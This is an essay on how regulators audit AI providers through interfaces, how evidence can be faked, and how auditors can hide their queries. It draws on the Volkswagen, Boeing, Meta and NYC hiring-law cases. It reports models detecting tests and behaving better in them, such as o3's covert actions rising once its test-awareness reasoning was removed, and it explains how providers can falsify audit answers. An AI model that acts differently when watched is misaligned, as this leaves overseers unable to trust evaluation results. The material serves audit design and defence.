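# Trusting or verifying AI providers: what regulators can learn through a company's interface, and what they can do when they cannot check

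## What a provider's interface can and cannot show a regulator

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system by someone outside the company that runs it. Governments have begun to write such audits into law. The company that builds or serves the system (the provider) has certain duties, such as treating job applicants fairly or keeping a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon. A public authority (the regulator) has to find out whether the provider meets them. The auditor is whoever examines the system, whether for the regulator, the provider or the public. A compliance regime consists of the duties and the evidence, checks and penalties that enforce them. Providers of the leading commercial systems mostly keep their models on their own computers, so outsiders reach them through an interface, which is either a chat window or an API (application programming interface) that lets other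 software send questions and receive answers.

Suppose a regulator sends 1,000 test questions to a company's API and gets 1,000 acceptable answers. To conclude that the company's product is acceptable, it has to assume that the model answering is the one customers use, that the regulator's identity did not affect the answers, and that the questions could have revealed a fault if there was one.

### What a clean test takes for granted

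The model available through a provider's API can differ from the product customers use, even if nobody intends it. A commercial chatbot combines a model with other software, such as hidden instructions placed before the user's question, filters, web search, memory and sometimes a router that sends different users to different versions. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini identical prompts through their APIs and their chatbot interfaces. Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the APIs. Changing the settings that the APIs expose did not reliably close the gap, and the researchers could not confirm that both interfaces used the same model.

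Testing through an interface can also make a provider look worse than it is. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held long conversations in which a simulated user voiced delusions and conspiracy theories. ChatGPT-4o referred that user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API, so a regulator testing only the API would have judged the product far worse on this point than it was. One API endpoint reversed its behaviour completely between tests two months apart. A dishonest provider could create such differences deliberately. *CertClaim* (2026), a proposal for checking which model a coding service runs, starts from the fact that the provider controls everything from the weights to the hidden instructions, and may substitute another model in all sessions or only in some.

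A company's interface can work when an official uses it and still give different answers from those other users get. The ride-hailing company Uber entered Portland, Oregon, illegally in December 2014 and used a software tool called Greyball to evade the city's inspectors. The Portland Bureau of Transportation later found that Uber had tagged 17 rider accounts, 16 of which belonged to government officials, and had denied 29 ride requests from enforcement officers. Fortune (2017) reported that the tool could also show its targets that no cars were available.

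An AI audit is often easier to spot than a rider's account because the regulator announces it. The provider can also distort the result by changing very few answers. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) consider a simple fairness test that compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision. With 400 questions, 200 for each group, flipping one decision moves that group's rate by half a percentage point. A provider can therefore hide one percentage point of disparity by changing two answers.

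Test results can mislead a regulator even if nobody at the company interferes, because some models recognise a test and behave better in it. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), from Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers deleted the model's reasoning about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.

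The 1,000 questions can also miss rare failures, even if they are a fair random sample of what customers ask. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, the chance that all 1,000 answers look fine is about 90% (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). Wang and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million; at one conversation each, that failure rate would produce more than 90,000 bad conversations a week. Other faults will not turn up in a random sample of any practical size. One example is a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only after a particular trigger, which the auditor would have to happen on.

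Even a perfect score on tests run through a company's API cannot rule out some risks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company may guard its public product well while protecting the stored weights poorly or using a riskier model internally.

Interface tests are still useful. A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because a provider has good reason to hide bad answers and little reason to invent them. If an inspector gets weapon instructions from the ordinary chat window, the finding holds even if the company is dishonest. For some questions, the interface may be all an auditor needs. Input and output data may be enough to examine whether an application has produced unlawful discrimination, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information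 Administration (NTIA).

### Levels of access

The usual terms for an auditor's level of access come from software testing. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted these terms to AI and argued that rigorous audits require more than black-box access.

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. For example, the auditor might ask a chatbot for a nerve-agent recipe in fifty different ways and read the replies.

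With white-box access, the auditor can also examine or test the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). The auditor might fine-tune the model, which means training it briefly on a few more examples, to see whether it still has a dangerous skill that it normally refuses to use.

Outside-the-box access is access to information about how the system is made and used, through its training data, code, logs, documents and staff. An auditor with this access might read the provider's unpublished test results and ask the engineers why they dropped one of the tests.

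There are many levels of grey-box access between black-box and white-box access. For example, an auditor might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, but not the model's weights. A regulator investigating an accident typically starts with black-box access, as *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes, and gets more only if the company that holds the model cooperates.

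### Depth and verifiability

How much an auditor can see is separate from whether what they see is genuine. Access is *trusted* if its results count as evidence only when the provider is honest about what it shows. It is *verifiable* if the auditor can detect a difference between what the provider shows and what is actually in use.

Even deep access can depend entirely on trusting the provider. A provider could give an auditor the weights of a better-behaved model that no customer has ever used, and the auditor might spend months studying it. The provider could also write false documents, or mislead with true ones. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company that picks the sample for a fairness audit can pass by choosing records that look representative, even when the full dataset fails. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability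 Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators of leading models now receive limited and "often unverifiable" information.

Shallow access, which shows an inspector only outputs, can be hard for a provider to fake. An inspector can open a customer account under another name and ask ordinary questions at odd hours. The provider cannot give the inspector special treatment without knowing which customer is the inspector, so its only safe course is to treat every customer as the rule requires. European product inspectors already have the power to acquire samples under a cover identity. The EU AI Act's *Article 74* extends that body of law to AI systems, and *Article 75a* gives the same powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor, for its tasks under the act.

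Secret sampling has limits. It fails if the provider discovers that a regulator is asking the questions, as happened in Portland. It works only on a system that already has customers, so it cannot inform a decision about whether to release one. It is also slow. At the rate Wang and colleagues kept to, 150 queries every three hours, 1,000 questions take most of a day. Automation makes that pace manageable, but a provider's terms of service may forbid it.

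An auditor that has to announce its test can mix in canary queries, which are questions whose true answers it already knows from another source, such as the provider's public service. Canaries alone give little protection. If a provider alters *m* of *n* answers and cannot tell the *k* canaries from the rest, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)^*k*, according to Godinot and colleagues. With two altered answers out of 400 and 20 canaries, the chance is about one in ten. They propose making the provider answer a much larger set of questions without learning which ones count, so that it has to falsify many more answers to get the same result. Cryptographic proofs and sealed hardware could make deeper access verifiable too, but they relocate trust rather than remove it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) makes this point about the proofs.

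Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which differ in how much auditors can verify. At the lowest level, auditors work mainly through an API for weeks or a few months and largely accept the company's statements without checking them. At the next level, they spend months reviewing documents, conducting interviews and running their own tests, but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Only the highest level aims to rule out deliberate deception, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that level not yet feasible.

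### The case for accepting trusted access

A compliance regime must decide when to accept evidence that is useful only if the provider is honest. There are reasonable arguments for accepting it often.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level, $1 million or more at the next, and several million dollars a year at the top two. A regulator responsible for hundreds of systems could not afford to audit them all, nor could it find enough auditors, since the profession is still small. Deeper audits also take up the time of the provider's staff, who must set up and supervise the auditors' access.

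Giving outsiders access also creates risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report supported by Google and published by the British defence institute RUSI, names seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. It concludes that each step towards deeper access increases both rigour and risk. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the provider's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues observe that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry trade secrets from one to another. Access also threatens privacy, because an auditor testing a lending system for discrimination may need loan applicants' personal files.

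Providers also know their systems best. The Frontier Model Forum says in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but cannot replace them. The forum is an industry body, but the point about providers' knowledge is fair. A regulator who accepts a company's word also has some protection, because the law can punish false statements. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access with minimal information may be suitable for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

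### The case against

A provider is most tempted to cheat when its system would otherwise fail, because repairing the system takes time and loses sales, while changing two answers in 400 takes almost no effort or money. Brundage and colleagues describe how, even without outright fraud, companies' safety teams face pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a product ships on time. They also argue that where nobody checks, a careless firm can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety, so a regime built on trust puts the careful firm at a disadvantage.

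The right response to a false statement also depends on how much harm is at stake. A fine is sensible when the company can pay for the harm its product causes, but it is a poor response when the statement concerned a model that helped someone make a biological weapon.

Penalties for lying also do nothing about errors the provider has not noticed. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for cases where a system changes after an audit and the finding no longer describes it. For example, an engineer may switch on a new tool, relax a filter or change which users reach which model, and the company may keep citing last month's result in good faith. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, the results can mislead its developer as well as the regulator.

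Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can probably contain the dangers of access with safeguards that are routine in other industries, such as on-site reading rooms, non-disclosure agreements and accounts that expire automatically. That seems right for documents but less certain for weights, because a leak cannot be undone.

But most of those dangers come from deep access, which verification does not always require. A regulator can buy ordinary answers under a false name for little more than the price of a subscription, without exposing model weights or loan files. Where customer traffic can settle the question, as it often can for discrimination or for a chatbot's refusal of dangerous requests, a regulator has little reason to take the provider's word. Verification is harder when the evidence exists only inside the company, such as evidence about an unreleased model, a claim about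 training data, or a system that customers never use. Checks are most expensive and riskiest in these cases, but a regulator that skips them may have no other way to find out that the company was wrong.

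## Volkswagen, Boeing and Meta: three regulators that relied on the company's own evidence

Regulators relied on companies' own evidence long before AI audits began. Carmakers and aircraft makers run many of the tests that decide whether their products may be sold, and online platforms publish data about their own advertising. Volkswagen built cars that behaved differently during the official test. Boeing employees who knew about dangerous software did not tell the regulator. Meta removed scam advertisements from the results of searches it expected officials to run.

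### Volkswagen's defeat device

In the United States, a carmaker must certify that its cars meet emissions standards before selling them, and it tests them again after production. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked only a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (2016). In the standard test, the car runs on rollers through a drive cycle, a fixed pattern of speeds that the government publishes in advance.

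Volkswagen began designing a new diesel engine for the American market in 2006. Its engineers could not make one that both sold well and met the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of pollutants linked to asthma attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) describes how they instead wrote software that recognised the published drive cycles used in emissions tests, which American law calls a defeat device. The software ran the car in a mode that met the standard during a test, then cut back the emissions controls on the road, where the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. In 2014 the engineers improved the software by having it also monitor the angle of the steering wheel. They installed the change in existing cars through an update that they told regulators would improve durability and emissions.

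The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, planned to use cars built to the stricter American standard to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean. It paid West Virginia University about $69,000 for the work, according to the team's slides, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The researchers were not looking for fraud when they exposed the gap.

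*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. One car exceeded the NOx standard by a factor of 15 to 35, and another by a factor of 5 to 20. In the California regulator's laboratory, the same two cars emitted about half the limit or less. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the standard on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on the mountain road. The paper identified the cars only by letter and limited its conclusions to those three. West Virginia University's news service named the two high emitters as Volkswagens (*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, WVU Today, 2015).

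The measurements proved that the laboratory results did not reflect how the cars performed on the road, but not why. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen's staff exploited that uncertainty by giving regulators test results, data and presentations that blamed innocent mechanical problems, while the regulators ran their own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* (2015) recounts that the company admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained the device, after the agencies demanded an explanation. By then the agencies had also made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an adequate answer. Outside measurements were enough to discredit the company's evidence, but the regulators also needed the power to keep its cars off the market to get the truth.

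The device was in about 590,000 cars in the United States, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, and reportedly in 11 million worldwide. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Its 2016 settlements, mainly to buy back cars and repair environmental damage, brought the American total to about $20 billion. Carder and colleagues noted that the EPA had sued Volkswagen over defeat devices once before, in 1974, and settled for $120,000.

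The EPA added screening for defeat devices to its oversight within days of announcing the violations. The 2017 settlement also required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed its violations.

European officials had a similar warning earlier, as researchers had measured high NOx emissions on European roads before the American study began. Elżbieta Bienkowska, then the EU industry commissioner, told a parliamentary inquiry that the Commission had no evidence of wrongdoing by particular carmakers before September 2015, although the official laboratory test was plainly no longer adequate. The problem probably went well beyond one company. The ICCT later reviewed tests of European diesel cars built before road testing began and found "suspicious" NOx levels in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. The ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious"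 itself, so the figures are evidence of likely defeat devices but don't prove that any one model had them.

The EU began testing NOx emissions on the road in 2017. The European Court of Auditors (2019) also listed new duties for national authorities to check cars already in use. The European Commission gained powers to test cars, withdraw approvals and impose penalties.

Road testing narrowed the gap but did not close it. The Commission initially allowed 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the road, more than twice the laboratory limit of 80. Agence Europe's *EU post-Dieselgate legislation is an improvement, not a panacea* reported that the auditors thought a proposed limit of 128 would have achieved more. According to EUbusiness, they also warned that carmakers might adapt their cars to the new test and that high costs could limit independent testing. Carder and colleagues had suggested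 using surprise drive cycles or changing the cycles periodically, to address the weakness Volkswagen exploited. Its engineers knew in advance exactly what the test would be, and AI companies have the same advantage when a regulator publishes its test questions.

### Boeing and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. It lacks the staff to check every part of the design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf while they stay on the company's payroll. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, roughly 1,500 of its employees worked in this programme, overseen by an FAA office of just over 40 people.

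The 737 MAX had a new software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

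MCAS originally worked only at high speed, but during development in 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail's control surface about four times as far. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but the key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they had not known. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had found in 2019 that Boeing's documents described MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for the FAA to assess the function as a whole.

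The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing had the test result in 2012, and employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of it but did not report it. The committee also published minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and more pilot training, and planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

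In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. As a result, neither the group's report on the aircraft nor the manuals airlines gave their pilots mentioned MCAS. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. A jury acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged. In November 2025, a judge dismissed the case against Boeing at the government's request, under a later agreement.

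More access might not have helped, because Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA could already see far more than any outside tester. But they lacked independence from their employer, and the FAA had too few people of its own to notice what was missing. Concealment also only partly explains the case, since one part of the agency knew about the change to MCAS and another did not.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the FAA approves the individual employees who act for it and assigns its own advisers to them. Managers who pressure these employees face penalties, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical design information. To address the four-second assumption, the Act also requires the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the safety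 findings for critical systems.

In 2019, the FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing the certificate that clears each new 737 MAX to fly. It returned part of that job in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare Boeing's work with a regular sample of aircraft that its own inspectors have checked.

### Meta's ad library in Japan

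Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a public database called the Ad Library, where anyone can search the ads on its platforms by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to see how many scam ads were running, including fake investment offers and invented celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion and that losing ads would reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

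According to *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, a December 2025 Reuters report based on internal documents, Meta employees then worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. Their stated aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, they found no scam ads in these searches on four consecutive days. A legislator from Japan's ruling party publicly praised the decline, and Japan did not impose the verification rule.

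Meta then extended the method to other countries, building keyword lists for each one to imitate what regulators there might search for. It also changed the library to show only active ads in searches by default, which hid the ads it had already blocked.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading, because the company also deleted them from its platforms. He said that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms, and that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. He also disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulation.

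That reply is partly right, since Meta did remove real scams and every search returned a true result. But the regulators were using a few searches to estimate the total number of scams, which works only if the company treats the ads those searches find like all the others. Once Meta cleaned up the popular search terms first, regulators could learn little from a clean result about ads that used other words. Suppose 1,000 scam ads are running and 100 of them contain the terms officials use. Deleting those 100 cuts the number of scams by a tenth, but the officials' count falls to zero. Godinot and colleagues use the episode as their main example of why an auditor may need to hide its questions.

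Meta also had a financial reason to prefer this approach. It earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried a higher legal risk, according to other internal documents described in Reuters stories and reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The company expected penalties of up to $1 billion. Stone said the documents gave a selective view of its efforts against fraud.

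Taiwan relied less on what Meta chose to show. It required platforms to verify all advertisers and, according to Meta employees, threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. The employees calculated that the fines could exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. Taiwan also built its own system to scan ads and a portal for citizens to report fraud. Its digital ministry credited the stricter rules with a 96% fall in investment scam ads. However, Meta's own analyses found that its systems showed ads blocked in Taiwan more often to users in other countries.

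### Facebook's faulty research data

A company can also supply wrong evidence without any sign that it meant to deceive. Through a project called Social Science One, Facebook (now Meta) gave academics a large data set on how its users interacted with links. In September 2021 The Washington Post reported that the data left out about half of Facebook's American users. Facebook had told researchers that the data covered everyone, but the American portion included only people whose activity on political pages revealed their political leanings. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

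The missing half was not random, so a larger sample would not have corrected the bias. People with clear political leanings probably share different links from people without them, so studies that treated the data as complete could reach the wrong conclusions about ordinary users. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error when the data did not match a report Facebook had published about its most widely viewed content. The EU can now fine large platforms that withhold data from researchers, but these researchers had received their data and had no direct way to see what was missing.

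### How the failures came to light

A regulator could have planned the road test more easily than any of the other discoveries. Anyone can buy or rent a car and measure its exhaust without the manufacturer's help, and the test's $69,000 cost is small for an agency that licenses a whole industry. Even so, Volkswagen had been selling the cars since the 2009 model year by the time anyone published such a measurement.

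No comparable outside test would have revealed what Boeing's employees knew about MCAS. That evidence was in simulator records, meeting minutes and internal messages, which investigators obtained only after people had died. The House committee collected about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. A regulator could have demanded the simulator results years earlier, but it would have needed its own engineers to recognize that the results mattered.

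Japanese officials could not have detected Meta's clean-up by searching the library more carefully, because Meta was tracking the terms people searched for. They could have compared the library with evidence that Meta did not control, such as complaints to police and losses recorded by banks. A British regulator, for example, found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023. Such figures measure the harm but do not show why the search results were clean. Meta's reasons came out only because Reuters obtained internal documents, and regulators cannot rely on leaks when they plan inspections.

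## New York City's hiring-software law, and how a fairness audit can be faked

When a regulator cannot rely on a company's own evidence, it can require an independent audit. New York City does this for some hiring software, and was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues. But the auditors work from records that employers and software vendors supply, and the city has seldom checked the results. Auditors who write their own test questions can also be misled, because a provider that knows which answers count can change a few of them.

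### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies from using certain software for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Such software might score a candidate's technical skills or rank applicants by their cover letters. The duty falls on the employer that uses the tool, not on the vendor, though the vendor may commission an audit that many of its customers share.

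The city's rules narrow the law considerably. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors needs no audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight a recruiter gives a score, so in practice each employer decides whether the law applies to it.

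The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the city does not approve auditors.

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 80 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 50 men and 30 women for interviews. The selection rate is 50% for men and 37.5% for women, so the impact ratio is 1.00 for men and 37.5/50, or 0.75, for women. The auditor repeats the calculation for each racial and ethnic group and for each combination of sex with race or ethnicity.

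If the tool scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. This can miss bias among the top scorers. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median but men take all of the top 20 places, the impact ratio for women is 1.00. An employer that interviews only the top 20 would still interview no women.

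Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. One example in the city's rules is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", with an impact ratio of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. Under that law, an employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant could cite a poor published ratio in a lawsuit. An employer that expects a bad result therefore has a reason to conclude that its tool falls outside Local Law 144.

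Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, rates and ratios. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The law does not require the employer to publish the underlying records or to send the audit to the city.

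### Whose records the auditor uses

The auditor normally calculates the ratios from historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. The employer or the vendor supplies those records, so the audit is a case of trusted access, and its result depends on the data they choose to hand over. In the example above, recording two rejected women as selected would raise the women's selection rate to 40% and their impact ratio to 0.80.

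Gaps in the records can have a larger effect. The auditor leaves out anyone whose sex or race is unknown and reports only how many such people there were. If 20 of the 50 rejected women fall into that group, whether through fraud or because they left a question blank, the women's rate becomes 30 out of 60 and their ratio becomes 1.00. A reader of the summary would see 20 unknowns but couldn't tell that all of them were rejected women. The number wouldn't look odd either, since an example in the city's rules leaves out 250 people and counts about 2,570.

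Combining employers' data can hide a disparity at one of them, even when every record is correct. The rules let an employer rely on an audit of several companies' combined data if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose a large employer has 500 applicants of each sex and selects 250 of each. A small one has 50 of each and selects 25 men and 10 women, for an impact ratio of 0.40. Combined, the selection rates are 50% for men and 47.3% for women, and the ratio is 0.95. Both employers may publish that figure. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says the companies don't have to have used the tool for the same kind of job.

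Employers may also limit the data to one region or period, although the audit should explain why. If an employer has too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The city has set no standard for test data and lets the auditor judge what is statistically significant. An honest and competent auditor could follow all these rules and still publish a misleading ratio.

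### The enforcement record

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about six months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The figure does not show how many employers were breaking the law, because those that posted nothing may have used no such software, or may have decided that it had too little influence on their decisions for the law to apply. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM, a human resources association, that the law was "absolutely toothless" and that employers had wide discretion over whether to comply. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 reports, covering 116 audits.

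In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had examined the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

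*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's. They add that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified the 32 companies as having published audits. The department was therefore checking employers that had made some effort to comply, and its sample could not have included an employer that used a tool and posted nothing.

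The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. In its guidance, it asks anyone complaining to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general help line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Receiving few complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most complaints get lost. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and reviews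 of technical documents. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the comptroller had found. The accepted changes should improve how the department handles cases it hears about, but will do less to uncover employers that disclose nothing.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. It also notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, so the city can demand records that Local Law 144 does not require employers to publish. In October 2026 The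 Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. The council also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Cunningham and Witt's August 2026 review of employment law on AI still singled out the comptroller's audit as the New York development.

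### When the provider knows which answers count

An auditor could avoid the problems with historical records by writing its own job applications and running them through the tool. But if the provider knows about the audit, it can give the auditor different answers from those its customers receive. Godinot and colleagues calculate how many answers the provider would have to change, assuming that it leaves its product unchanged and overrides selected answers before they reach the auditor.

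They measure unfairness by the demographic parity gap, which is the share of one group that receives a favourable decision minus the other group's share. With the rates used earlier, 50% for men and 37.5% for women, the gap is 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. The provider passes if the gap, whichever group it favours, is no larger than a tolerance the auditor sets.

One altered answer shifts a small group's rate more than a large group's, so the provider gets the most from each change in the smaller group. If *d* is the true size of the gap, *t* the tolerance and *s* the number of people in the smaller group, each change closes the gap by at most 1/*s*. The provider has to close it by *d* − *t*, so the number of altered answers, *m*, must be at least

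*m* = (*d* − *t*) × *s*, rounded up.

With 400 questions, half for each group, and 0.01 to hide, this gives the two altered answers mentioned earlier. If the smaller group made up only a tenth of the questions, one altered answer would be enough.

An audit of 400 questions is too small to measure a gap of one percentage point. If about half of each group receives a favourable decision, chance alone typically moves the measured gap by about five points. A provider is more likely to need to hide a gap large enough for the audit to detect. Hiding a ten-point gap takes 20 altered answers, which is only 5% of the total.

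Canary queries can expose the changes only if the provider fails to recognise them. Allowing for that, the chance that at least one of *k* canaries catches the provider is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*,

where *n* is the number of questions and *q* is the probability that the provider cannot recognise a canary and leave it alone. If the provider can spot one canary in five (*q* = 0.8), the chance that 20 canaries reveal two altered answers in 400 falls from about 9.5% to 7.7%. Canaries do much better against larger frauds: with 20 altered answers, 20 perfectly disguised canaries catch the provider 64% of the time. But to have a 95% chance of catching just two, the auditor would need to know the true answers to about 310 of the 400 questions, and would then hardly need the audit.

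Canaries may also be hard to obtain, because hiring software often has no public version that an auditor could query in advance. For an audit based on historical data, the city could ask a few applicants whether they got an interview and compare their replies with the records the auditor received. Checking with twenty applicants would probably miss two false entries among hundreds, but it could catch cruder tampering.

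An earlier paper, *Robust ML Auditing Using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2025), showed that an auditor who already knows the correct answers can detect manipulation, provided the company does not know exactly what the auditor knows. A regulator may struggle to keep that knowledge secret, especially if it tests many companies with the same data. In Godinot and colleagues' method, the auditor hides its choice of questions instead.

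### Hiding the questions among many others

Their protocol has four steps:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of possible questions, the candidate set. Either side may propose it, and the other may ask for additions or deletions until it is representative.
2. The provider runs its model on the whole candidate set and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the table without revealing its contents, so it cannot change the answers later.
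3. The auditor secretly picks a random sample of the questions, adds its canaries and fetches the answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading an entry in someone else's database without revealing which one.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the sample and checks the canaries.

Private information retrieval lets an auditor look up an answer in a provider's table without revealing which one it wanted. Suppose the table holds four answers: 1, 0, 1, 1. The auditor wants the third, so it writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0, encrypts each number and sends the result. The provider multiplies each answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds up the products. The encryption allows this arithmetic without the key. The total is an encrypted 1, which only the auditor can read. The provider cannot tell which answer the auditor wanted, because the list was encrypted and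 every answer in the table went into the calculation.

The provider now has to falsify answers without knowing which of them the auditor will read. Theorem 1 in the paper gives a number of changes that is enough for it to pass with a chosen probability, 1 − δ:

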